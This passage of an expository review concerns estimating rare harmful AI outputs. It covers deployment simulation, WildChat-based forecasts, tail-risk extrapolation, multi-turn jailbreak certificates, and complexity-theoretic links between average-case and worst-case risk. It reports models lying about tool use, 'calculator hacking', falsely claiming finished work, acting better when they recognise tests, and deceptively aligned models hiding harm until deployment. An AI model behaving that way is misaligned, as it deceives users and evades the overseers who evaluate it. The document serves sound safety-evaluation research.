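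Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the gap narrows to 20 correct out of 27 against 16 when small changes are included. Three of the six misses for the challenging prompts also occurred because none of the models produced extremist content on those prompts, so the method could not predict whether it would become more or less common.

Williams and colleagues also compared the predicted rates with the actual ones. Across 60 pairs of category and model, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. A high correlation is easier to achieve here because some categories are always common and others always rare, and a forecaster who assumed that the rates would not change might also do well.

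The researchers tested that possibility. Their first preregistered hypothesis was that the simulation would predict GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming each rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. The data did not support it. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only three of the nine whose rates changed less.

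Williams and colleagues registered a first set of these forecasts on 6 March 2026 and replaced it on 20 April, after GPT-5.4 was public but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They later found and corrected errors in the figures for both comparison methods. The simulation still predicted rates better than the challenging prompts did (p = 0.047), but they no longer regard that result as confirmatory because they had seen the outcomes before making the corrections.

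The following figures from Williams and colleagues show where the simulation helped and where it did not. All are incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
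| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. Its largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast, whereas a forecast of no change from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

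An error like this could come from the weights, if GPT-5.4's users sent different messages from GPT-5.2's, or from the harm scores, if the new model behaved differently in the simulation. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic through GPT-5.4. The messages were then correct, so any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation was the main source of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. For these models and this product, conversations from the previous few months were a good substitute for future ones.

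However, usage changed over time. In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. OpenAI changed its models' instructions during those weeks, which may explain part of the variation. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent traffic to reduce the problem.

Real conversations also help with the harm scores, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as real use or tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional evaluations. Random characters, or a word repeated ten thousand times, would presumably also look like a test.

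The study also measured only part of the traffic. It left out business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, developers who use the models through OpenAI's API, and users of the coding tool Codex. It also omitted conversations with attached files, temporary chats, and all conversations of users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. All of these inputs have a weight of zero in the main forecasts. People who plan to misuse a model have good reason to use temporary chats or refuse permission, so the missing traffic may well be riskier than the rest.

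OpenAI has since used the method on some of the traffic that the study omitted. Coding agents are harder to simulate because their behaviour depends on files and services that change as they work. Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the responses of the agents' tools. When this simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool use, another model trying to tell real sessions from simulated ones picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also includes deployment simulation among the company's current methods.

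### Public chat logs as a substitute

Few people outside a company can see its logs, so an outside auditor who wants measured weights needs another source of conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who work at OpenAI, tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats. They took about 100,000 of these conversations, had five recent OpenAI models write new final replies, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in OpenAI's own traffic.

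The old conversations predicted actual rates better than one might expect. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rates. In a related test by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent traffic. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the rate seen in real use, although the models in the original conversations could not have behaved that way.

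Sheahan and Carroll associate six of the categories with agents, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work. Prediction errors in these six were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and few resemble the long tasks that people now give to agents. Measured weights therefore depend on which product is sampled as well as on who uses it.

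Another experiment by Sheahan and Carroll suggests that the choice of weights matters less for comparing models than for estimating absolute risk. They gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that generates conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two sets of inputs were very different but produced almost the same ranking of the 11 models, agreeing on 53 of 55 pairs.

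Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour in high-stakes situations, or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common and fairly mild failures. If the second explanation is right, a developer can learn little from the agreement about rare and serious harm. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

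### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

If the true failure rate is p and a tester draws n inputs independently, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This probability falls to 5% when pn equals ln 20, or about 3. A tester who sees no failures in n samples can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

For the 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the limit is 0.003%, as Sheahan and Carroll also report. A million conversations without a failure would lower it to 0.0003%, which would still allow 3,000 failures a day in a service that handles a billion daily messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including one, and ruling out a rate that high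 would take 30 million conversations without a failure.

The 3/n rule assumes that the tester notices every failure. When Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, they assumed only that their audit would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. Under these assumptions, the lowest rate they could rule out was about 0.0029%, nearly seven times the limit from the 3/n rule. For its simulations in general, OpenAI puts the lowest measurable rate at about one in 200,000 messages.

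The rule works for any weights from which a tester can draw samples, but the resulting limit applies only to the distribution sampled. A million random strings without a failure would limit the risk under uniform weights to three in a million, but the failure rate on English would remain unknown. A tester can also sample risky conversations more often than they occur and then correct for the difference, which Williams and colleagues suggest as a future extension. For example, a tester who drew a certain kind of conversation at 100 times its real frequency would divide the weight of each such conversation by 100.

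Another way to get more information from a sample is to measure how close each input comes to causing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply shows a given behaviour. Since replies vary from run to run, a query that gets a refusal on one run may have a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a harmful answer on the next. The elicitation probability is the harm score h(x) when the judge gives each reply a 0 or a 1.

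Jones and colleagues want to use a small test to predict the highest elicitation probability among a much larger number of queries. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Under fairly general conditions, extreme value theory (the statistics of maxima) implies that the upper tail of such scores takes one of three forms, and they argue for the Gumbel distribution. In its tail, the logarithm of the fraction of queries that exceed a given score, plotted against that score, is approximately a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

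As an invented example of what the line implies, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 0.001 and the top 0.1% reach 0.01. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −6.9 and −4.6, so shrinking the group tenfold multiplies the logarithm by two-thirds. If the pattern continues, the logarithm is −3.1 for the most dangerous query in 10,000 and −2.0 for the most dangerous in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 5% and 13%. No query in the test had more than a small chance of success, but according to the forecast, wider use will produce a query with a much higher chance.

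Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using queries written by another model. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their test sizes for this task, the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

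Many small probabilities can also add up. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, there is a 63% chance of at least one such reply.

The forecasts depend on only ten points, so an unusual sample can distort them. They also assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when this assumption fails, and they point out that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. The method can therefore extend measured usage to more inputs, but not to different kinds.

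Measuring elicitation probabilities directly takes many samples, because some harmful replies are extremely rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plainly harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on this measure, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

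To test with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues alter a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often. They collect harmful replies from the copy and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Direct testing would need 10 to 20 times as many samples. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial systems.

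Angell and colleagues' results on paraphrases create a difficulty for every choice of weights. The team had another language model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. Many rewrites changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For the model Phi-4, the probability of a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but for a rewrite with nearly the same meaning it was 19%, about 200,000 times as high.

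A log that contains only the first version would make the question look safe. Simplicity weights would not separate the two versions either, because both are short, similarly worded English questions and should have fairly close complexities and weights. A tester has to sample many phrasings of each request, whatever the weights.

Angell and colleagues show that such sampling can predict the risk from new phrasings. They estimated the harm probabilities for 30% of the rewritten requests and used them to accurately predict the chance that the worst of the remaining requests would exceed a given level. But because the researchers divided the rewrites at random, versions of the same question ended up in both groups, so the experiment is a much better test of new wordings than of new topics.

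### Stating the distribution in advance

Testers without suitable logs can define a distribution themselves and publish it with the result. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues do this for whole conversations in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026). In their method, C3LLM, they start with a harmful goal, such as learning how to make a particular poison, and collect 100 related questions that are less openly harmful. They connect questions whose meanings are similar but not nearly identical. A conversation is a sequence of these questions, drawn according to fixed rules.

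Wang and colleagues compare four sets of rules. The first draws questions at random and sometimes adds a jailbreak to them. The second follows connections between related questions, and the third does the same but must end with a question close to the harmful goal. The fourth tends to move closer to the goal after the model answers and further away after a refusal. For each goal and each set of rules, they draw 50 conversations, have GPT-4o judge whether any reply is catastrophic, and calculate a 95% confidence interval, which they call a certificate, for the probability of a catastrophic reply.

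The table gives the median lower and upper limits that Wang and colleagues found for 40 goals related to cybercrime.

| How the questions are drawn | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Nova Premier |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, some with a jailbreak | 0.721 to 0.935 | 0.028 to 0.205 | 0.000 to 0.071 |
| Along connections | 0.472 to 0.753 | 0.123 to 0.371 | 0.001 to 0.106 |
| Along connections to a harmful final question | 0.543 to 0.813 | 0.195 to 0.467 | 0.001 to 0.106 |
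| In response to refusals | 0.543 to 0.813 | 0.195 to 0.467 | 0.000 to 0.071 |

The lowest upper limit in the table, 0.071, comes from 50 conversations without a catastrophe, so even a perfect result in a sample this small cannot rule out a failure rate of 7%. The limit is slightly higher than the 0.06 from the 3/n rule because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% for error at each end.

The three models rank in the same order under all four sets of rules, but the set that produces the highest failure rate varies by model. Random questions with occasional jailbreaks produce the highest rate for DeepSeek-R1 and the lowest for Claude Sonnet 4. A developer who saw only the first row would conclude that Claude Sonnet 4 rarely fails on these goals, but its failure rate is 20% or more in the last two rows. The questions come from the same collections each time, so most of the difference must come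 from the jailbreaks, the weights and the order of the questions.

A certificate of this kind has the main advantages of uniform weights. Anyone can repeat the test without private data, and it works on a model whose inner workings are secret. It also covers far more than a fixed list of attacks, since 100 questions can form up to ten billion sequences of five. In the main experiments, the first three sets of rules choose uniformly among the questions available at each step, so they keep much of the simplicity of uniform weights without producing gibberish. The fourth set favours some questions over others, depending on whether the model has just refused.

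However, the certificate applies only to the stated distribution. Wang and colleagues sometimes claim more, writing that a lower limit of 0.4 means that at least 40% of the possible sequences can lead to a catastrophe. This follows only when all the sequences are equally likely. Otherwise a few very likely sequences could account for the whole 40%. Also, no statistical test can show that real attackers choose their questions the way the rules describe.

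### Inputs missing from the logs

Most long messages are unique, so even a huge log contains only a tiny share of what people might send. The Good–Turing estimate puts the probability that the next input is new at roughly the fraction of log entries that appear only once. If 95% of the messages in a log are unique, about 95% of the next day's messages will be new, and a frequency table would give all of them a weight of zero. Replaying a random sample of the log avoids this problem as long as new messages come from the same distribution, because the average harm in the sample is then a fair estimate of the average harm in all traffic, including messages that nobody has sent before.

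New users are one source of change. Suppose that, after release, a new group sends 1% of all messages and the model fails on a tenth of those messages. This adds 100 failures per 100,000 messages, more than the rate for GPT-5.4 in any category of disallowed content except sexual content. The old log puts no limit on the new group's failure rate. If the group's inputs follow a computable distribution, universal risk gives a limit, but that limit includes the dominance constant for the group.

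New products can change usage even when the users stay the same. The large errors that Sheahan and Carroll found for agents give some idea of the effect, because WildChat predates most of the tools that agents now use. Williams and colleagues caution that their good results cover a series of similar models and do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

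The new model's replies also lead to new inputs. Williams and colleagues replay only one reply per conversation, so their main test omits what a user would say next. In early experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. The omission could matter more for an attacker who changes approach after each refusal, or for a user the model gradually draws into a harmful exchange.

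Sampling risky conversations more heavily does not solve the problem of missing inputs. Correcting for the oversampling can reduce a rare conversation's weight to its real frequency, but it cannot give weight to a conversation that is not in the log. Williams and colleagues similarly point out that if a new ability introduces a rare failure that old conversations do not trigger, reweighting those conversations will not reveal it.

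## The case for worst-case testing, and when simplicity weights amount to it

Every weighting described so far treats inputs as if they arrived by chance, but an attacker chooses them. Schneier's foreword to the textbook *Security Engineering* distinguishes reliable programs, which have to work despite random faults, from secure ones, which have to work against an intelligent opponent who wants them to fail in the worst way at the worst time. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* describes how hard security is even for tiny programs such as cryptographic protocols, which computers use to identify users and authenticate transactions. A protocol may involve only two to five messages, yet people routinely find errors in well-known ones years after publication, because the opponent can alter messages at will.

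### An opponent who chooses the input

If an attacker knows one input with a harm score of 1 and sends only that input, the expected risk for that attacker is 1, however low it is for everyone else. For any distribution P, expected risk is at most the worst-case risk, H. Unlike the bound from universal risk, this bound has no dominance constant and doesn't require P to be computable. H is also the smallest bound that holds for every population.

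A low average may also not be low enough. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines a behaviour as catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world, and gives the example of an AI engineering assistant that suggests building a doomsday device. If a model did something like this on one in a trillion inputs, a service handling a billion messages a day would have a 31% chance of at least one catastrophe within a year. That calculation assumes nobody is looking for the failure. But users may search for catastrophic inputs with more resources than the developer's testers had, and anyone who finds one can publish it.

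The opponent could also be the model itself. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* recommends looking for systems that are arguably infallible whenever an AI system or another person is optimising against the developers, because an unaligned AI will probably find a harmful option that people miss. The Alignment Research Center discusses "deceptively aligned" models, which pretend to be harmless during training so that they can cause harm later. If such a model can recognise tests, it will mostly fail on inputs that testers don't send.

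So far, good average performance has not guaranteed good worst-case performance. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes all machine-learning systems of the time, including game-playing systems far better than any human, as vulnerable to adversarial attack. It raises the possibility that worst-case robustness will continue to lag behind average ability as systems improve.

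### Why the maximum is so hard to measure

A failure found in testing sets a lower limit on the worst-case risk, but a tester can set an upper limit only by trying every input. There are more than 10^395 possible prompts of 200 keyboard characters, far too many to test.

A mathematical proof could replace the search. Researchers have proved worst-case properties of small neural networks, for example that no slight change to a particular image will alter the network's label for it. Harm has no such simple definition, so a proof about a language model would have to rely on the judge. If the judge is a neural network, it and the model form one larger network, and the proof would have to show that that network's output stays low on every allowed input. Nobody has done this for a large language model, and even a successful proof would not rule out harm that the judge fails to detect.

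Worst-case risk is also of little use for comparing models. If every model has at least one input with a harm score near 1, they all get nearly the same result. Taking the maximum over replies as well as inputs would make the comparison even less useful. Models usually choose each token at random, and unless the developer excludes unlikely tokens, every token has some chance of being chosen. Any harmful text is then a possible reply to any input, so every model scores 1.

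The Alignment Research Center proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophe without finding an input that causes one. One method approximates the signals in each layer of the network by a bell-shaped distribution and carries the approximation forward, layer by layer, to the judge's verdict. This might reveal risks that sampling cannot. Suppose the judge reports a catastrophe only when 20 features of an action are all extreme, and each is extreme for one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^(−40), far too low for any sample to detect. If they were always extreme together, the probability would be 1 in 100, so the estimate depends heavily on the independence assumption. In experiments so far, the center's methods have not beaten importance sampling (oversampling risky inputs and then correcting their weights).

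These methods still need a distribution of inputs. The center suggests treating a red team as a random process and asking how likely it is to produce a catastrophic input. This works as a worst-case test only if the process gives the worst input a substantial probability, even though nobody knows which input that is. Algorithmic probability does this up to a constant factor.

### Running time under algorithmic probability

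The result comes from Li and Vitanyi's *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity* (1992), which is about the running time of algorithms. One of their examples is Quicksort, which sorts a list by picking one item, separating the rest into smaller and larger items, and doing the same to each part. On a randomly ordered list of n items, it takes time proportional to n log n on average. But if it always picks the first item, it takes time proportional to n² on a list that is already sorted, because each round removes only one item. For a million items, n log n is about 20 million and n² is a trillion. Sorted lists are extremely rare among random ones, but they have short descriptions, and people often give them to sorting programs.

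The theorem covers any algorithm that halts on every input. If the inputs of each length are weighted in proportion to m(x), its average running time is at least some fraction of its worst-case running time, and that fraction is the same for every length.

The proof uses dominance. For each length n, let aₙ be the total algorithmic probability m(x) of all inputs x of that length. Let P be the distribution that gives all of aₙ to the input on which the algorithm is slowest (the first in alphabetical order if there are several). A program can approximate P from below, because it can find the slowest input by trying them all and can approximate m from below. By dominance, there is a constant c such that P(x) ≤ c · m(x) for every x. The slowest input of length n therefore has an algorithmic probability of at least aₙ/c, so the weighted average running time for length n is at least 1/c of the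 maximum.

Quicksort's average running time under m is therefore proportional to n². The constant c is about 2^K(P), and a program for P normally has to contain the algorithm. According to Li and Vitanyi, how close the average comes to the worst case depends on how easy the worst-case inputs are to describe.

### From running time to harm

Li and Vitanyi apply their proof to time and memory, but it also works for other quantities that a program can calculate for each input. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, adapt it to wrong answers, which are closer to harmful replies than time and memory are. Suppose an algorithm for a yes-or-no problem makes errors, but at each length n the inputs it gets wrong have at most 1/n³ of the simplicity weight for that length. A program can go through all inputs of length n, compare the algorithm's answers with the correct ones, and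 print the first input the algorithm gets wrong. The program's length is about log n + 2 log log n bits to specify n, plus a fixed number for the rest. For large n, an input printed by such a short program would have more than 1/n³ of the weight, which contradicts the assumption. The algorithm can therefore make errors at only finitely many lengths, and so on only finitely many inputs.

This conclusion is trivial for a language model, which accepts only finitely many inputs. A useful result would need a small constant. The same kind of search gives a value for the constant, although neither paper applies the search to harm. Let M be the model, J the judge, and H(n) the highest harm score on any input of length n. Consider a program that contains M and J, reads n from a separate tape, and does the following.

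1. It lists all inputs of length n.
2. It runs M on each one and uses J to calculate the harm score.
3. It prints the first input with the highest score.

If the model's replies are random, the program can go through all possible replies to calculate the average score. For a conversation, it generates the model's replies itself. The program's length is K(M, J) plus a fixed number of bits, so the worst input of length n has a weight of at least 2^(−K(M, J)−O(1)), given n. Let R(n) be the universal risk from inputs of length n under these weights. The worst input contributes one term to R(n), and the weights add up to at most 1. Therefore

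2^(−K(M, J)−O(1)) · H(n) ≤ R(n) ≤ H(n)

Suppose the model has 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each. Stored directly, they take up 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes. Even without counting the judge, the factor on the left is 2^(−128 billion), or about 10^(−38.5 billion). A developer would have to show that R(n) is less than half of this number to conclude that no input of length n has a harm score above 0.5.

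A simpler argument gives a better bound. Given n, any input of n bits has a program that contains it literally and is only a fixed number of bits longer, so its weight is at least 2^(−n−O(1)). If the model accepts up to a million tokens, or roughly 4 million characters, its longest inputs have about 32 million bits and weights of at least about 2^(−32 million), far above the bound from the search argument. The search program is shorter than the literal one only when the input is longer than the description of the model, and this model cannot accept inputs that long. Even if the parameters could be compressed to a tenth of their size, the description would be 400 times as long as the longest input, so for a realistic model the transferred theorem adds nothing to the simpler bound.

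The actual weight of the worst input may be much higher than either bound. The repeated word in the invented example has a complexity of only 40 bits, but its weight comes from its own pattern, and a worst input with no pattern would not have this extra weight.

### Complexity given the model

Nearly all the bits in the constant describe the model and the judge. If the reference machine can read M and J from the separate tape, the program needs only the instructions for the search. Their length, c, is the same for every model. The program doesn't need n either, because the model's length limit leaves a finite number of allowed inputs and one search can cover them all. If R is now the universal risk with weights 2^(−K(x | M, J)), then

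2^(−c) · H ≤ R ≤ H

Universal risk is now within a constant factor of worst-case risk, and the factor does not grow with the size of the model. It is small only if the reference machine can express the search in a few bits. With a 20-bit search instruction, the factor is about a million. In an ordinary programming language, the search might take a hundred characters, or 800 bits. The factor would then be about 2^800, and the inequality would again be of no practical use.

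In the invented example, suppose a 20-bit instruction finds the worst input of a given length. Each of the three failures is the only one of its length, so the instruction and the length are enough to identify it. Specifying the length takes 9 bits for the phrase (25 characters), 10 for the random-looking string (40 characters) and 24 for the repeated word (50,000 characters).

| Failure | Complexity in bits | Complexity given the model and judge |
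|---|---|---|
| Common phrase | 45 | 29 |
| Repeated word | 40 | 40 |
| Random-looking string | 270 | 30 |

The repeated word stays at 40 bits because describing it through the search would take 44. The random-looking string, whose weight was negligible before, now has half the weight of the phrase and about a thousand times that of the repeated word. The string looks random only to someone who can't search the model for failures.

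Less harmful inputs also keep some weight. A program can rank all inputs by harm score and print the one at position r, which takes about log r + 2 log log r more bits than printing the worst. This method gives the thousandth input about 1/100,000 of the weight of the first. A harmless greeting also keeps its weight, because it is simple. The result is still an average over many inputs, but it can't fall below the maximum by more than a factor of 2^c.

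This version of simplicity weighting loses some of the original's advantages. Each model has its own weights, so two models can no longer be tested on the same prompts with the same weights, and the weights can't be fixed before training ends. Finding the worst input is also as hard as in worst-case testing. The weights describe an attacker with a copy of the model and unlimited computing time. Conversational complexity also depends on the model to a small extent, because it takes the model's replies as given and they reveal something about the model.

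### What a time limit changes

Real attackers have limited computing time. Levin complexity, Kt(x), accounts for this by adding the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. In the search through all prompts of 200 characters, the number of prompts contributes 1,314 bits to the logarithm of the running time. If one run of the model takes about 4 trillion operations, that adds another 42 bits, for a total of 1,356 plus the length of the search program. A program that stores the prompt verbatim needs 1,314 bits for the text and about 10 for the time to print it, plus a few instructions. Exhaustive search therefore no longer gives a lower total than storing the prompt, even when the machine can read the model, and the link to worst-case risk disappears.

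Li and Vitanyi asked whether average and worst-case running times could still match under a distribution computable in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that is at most some fixed power of the input's length. Miltersen (1990), in *The Complexity of Malign Ensembles*, calls a distribution "malign" if the two running times match under it. He shows that no polynomial-time computable distribution is malign for the class of superlinear algorithms, whose running time grows faster than the input's length.

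A weaker connection still holds under the time limit. Let K^t(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t is a fixed polynomial in the length of x. *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions* (Antunes and Fortnow, 2005) compares the weights 2^(−K^t(x)) with samplable distributions, from which a randomised program can draw inputs in polynomial time. Samplable distributions are a plausible model of users, since people and their software must produce each input in a reasonable time.

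Antunes and Fortnow assume that some problems solvable in exponential time can't be solved by circuits of much less than exponential size, even with certain powerful subroutines. Under this assumption, they show that for every samplable distribution there is a time limit t at which the weights 2^(−K^t(x)) dominate the distribution, up to a factor polynomial in the input's length. The guarantee for unknown populations therefore has a time-bounded counterpart. To sample from a distribution that dominates these weights up to a polynomial factor, one can draw a random program, run it for t steps and use whatever it prints.

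The relation between average and worst case now depends on computational depth. *Computational Depth* (Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, 2006) defines the basic version as K^t(x) − K(x), the number of extra bits a program needs to print x if it has to be fast. A string of zeros has little depth because a short program prints it quickly, and a random string has little depth because no short program prints it at any speed. A deep string has a short description that takes a very long time to carry out. A model's worst input can be deep. Given the model, a 20-bit search instruction may be enough to find a 200-character prompt when time is unlimited, while a fast program might need up to about 1,314 bits.

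Antunes and Fortnow characterise the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time on average under every samplable distribution. With their assumption, these are exactly the problems for which, at every polynomial time limit, some algorithm takes at most

2^(O(K^t(x) − K(x) + log |x|))

steps on each input x. Good average performance therefore guarantees good performance on every shallow input, even if an opponent chooses it. On deep inputs, the running time may grow exponentially with the depth.

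Lu and Oliveira (2022), in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, present a version that needs no unproved assumption. It replaces K^t with a probabilistic measure, pK^t, in which the program can also read a long random string. A string x has a pK^t of at most k if, for at least two-thirds of all random strings, some k-bit program, which may depend on the random string, prints x within the time limit. The proof needs an efficient counterpart of the coding theorem, which is proved for pK^t but holds for K^t only under an unproved assumption.

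One step of that proof also applies to harm. Let R_t be the sum of 2^(−K^t(x | M, J)) · h(x) over all inputs, and consider the inputs of length n that have a harm score of at least 0.5 and a time-bounded complexity of j bits. If there are N of them, they contribute at least N · 2^(−j)/2 to R_t, so N is at most 2^(j+1) · R_t. A program with no time limit can use the model and judge to list these inputs, and it needs only log N further bits to pick out any one of them. Specifying n and j takes a number of bits proportional to log n. Every such input therefore satisfies

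K^t(x | M, J) − K(x | M, J) ≥ log(1/R_t) − O(log n)

If R_t is very low, any remaining failures must be deep. For example, suppose R_t is 2^(−100) and the inputs are 1,314 bits long. Since n and j each take about 17 bits to specify, every remaining failure has a depth of at least about 65 bits, minus the length of the fixed instructions. A developer would struggle to establish such a low value by sampling. Even if testers could draw inputs in proportion to these weights, a million draws without a failure would only bound the risk at about 2^(−18), which is too high for the inequality to rule anything out.

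The time limit t determines how closely the weighting approximates worst-case testing. If t allows a billion runs of the model, a short program can test a billion inputs from any easily generated list and print the worst one. That input then gets a substantial weight, even if it looks random. An input that such searches can't find needs a pattern of its own to get much weight. Choosing t therefore requires estimating how much attackers search and how cleverly.

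### The gap between average and worst case in 2026

Samplable distributions also appear in a major open problem in complexity theory about the polynomial hierarchy, a family of problems that includes NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. Deciding whether a model fails on some input of at most n bits is an NP problem if the model and judge run quickly, because one run can confirm a proposed failure. Deciding whether there is a short set of instructions with which the model never fails belongs to the next level, because a proposed set has to work for every input.

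Suppose that efficient randomised algorithms could solve every problem in the hierarchy on average, under every samplable distribution. Nobody knows whether they could also solve every problem in the worst case. In 2021 Shuichi Hirahara proved a weaker result, that average-case efficiency would give worst-case algorithms that run in time 2^(O(n/log n)), slightly better than exponential.

*The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the open problem is equivalent to a question about time-bounded complexity. The task is to tell strings that have a short program with time limit t from strings that have none even with a longer limit. (The programs may call a subroutine for problems in the hierarchy.) In the standard version, the longer limit is a polynomial in t, such as t², which would turn a limit of a million steps into a trillion.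 In the harder version, the longer limit exceeds t only by an amount that depends on the length of the string. The standard version has an efficient algorithm exactly when the hierarchy can be solved efficiently on average, and the harder version has one exactly when the hierarchy can be solved efficiently in the worst case. Average-case efficiency therefore implies worst-case efficiency if and only if an efficient algorithm for the standard version implies one for the harder version.

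Goldberg and colleagues also prove that no "relativizing" argument can establish this implication. A relativizing argument is one that still holds when every program can call the same extra subroutine. Many standard proofs in complexity theory relativize.

For weighting failures, the paper supports the view that the gap between average-case and worst-case guarantees comes from time limits. With unlimited time, the 1992 theorem closes the gap with a proof of a few lines. Whether it can be closed with limited time is still an open problem. But the new results concern how hard whole classes of problems become as inputs grow. They do not give a figure for a particular model's worst-case risk or reduce the constant for an 8-billion-parameter model.

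Goldberg and colleagues also describe a related result that is closer to an attacker's situation. Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma proved that if efficient randomised algorithms cannot solve every NP problem, then each such algorithm often errs on some samplable distribution. The distribution may differ between algorithms, just as an attacker may choose different inputs for each model.

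## How much the guarantee says in numbers

For every computable population of users, the expected risk is at most universal risk multiplied by the dominance constant c. Whether this limit is useful for a real model therefore depends on the sizes of universal risk and c. Burden and colleagues estimated universal risk for four models by adding up the simplicity weights of the harmful conversations in their red-team transcripts. The total was highest for a plain language model without safety training, at 1.15 × 10^(−13), or about 2^(−43).

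Suppose that this is the model's universal risk. Since c is about 2^K(P), the guarantee becomes

expected risk under P ≤ 2^K(P) × 2^(−43) = 2^(K(P) − 43)

No harm score exceeds 1, so expected risk can't either, and a limit of 1 or more rules nothing out. The guarantee is therefore informative only if the population's distribution can be computed by a program of fewer than 43 bits, which is the information in six and a half random keyboard characters. For the other three models, the program can be slightly longer.

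| Model | Estimated universal risk | Longest useful description of the users | In random keyboard characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 2^(−43) | 43 bits | 6.5 |
| Context distillation | 2^(−50) | 50 bits | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 2^(−57) | 57 bits | 8.6 |
| Rejection sampling | 2^(−73) | 73 bits | 11 |

Even these allowances are too generous, because the sums cover only the conversations the testers had, so the true universal risk is higher. The sum for rejection sampling, in which the model writes several replies and a filter removes harmful ones, is based on only 22 harmful conversations.

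The allowance also can't exceed the complexity of the simplest input that makes the model fail completely. An input x with a harm score of 1 adds 2^(−K(x)) to universal risk, so the limit on expected risk is at least 2^(K(P) − K(x)). This limit is below 1 only if the population P takes fewer bits to describe than x does. The simplest harmful conversation with the plain model, in which the user writes "Talk dirty to me", has an estimated complexity of 43.7 bits. The guarantee for that model is therefore informative only about populations that take fewer than about 43.7 bits to describe.

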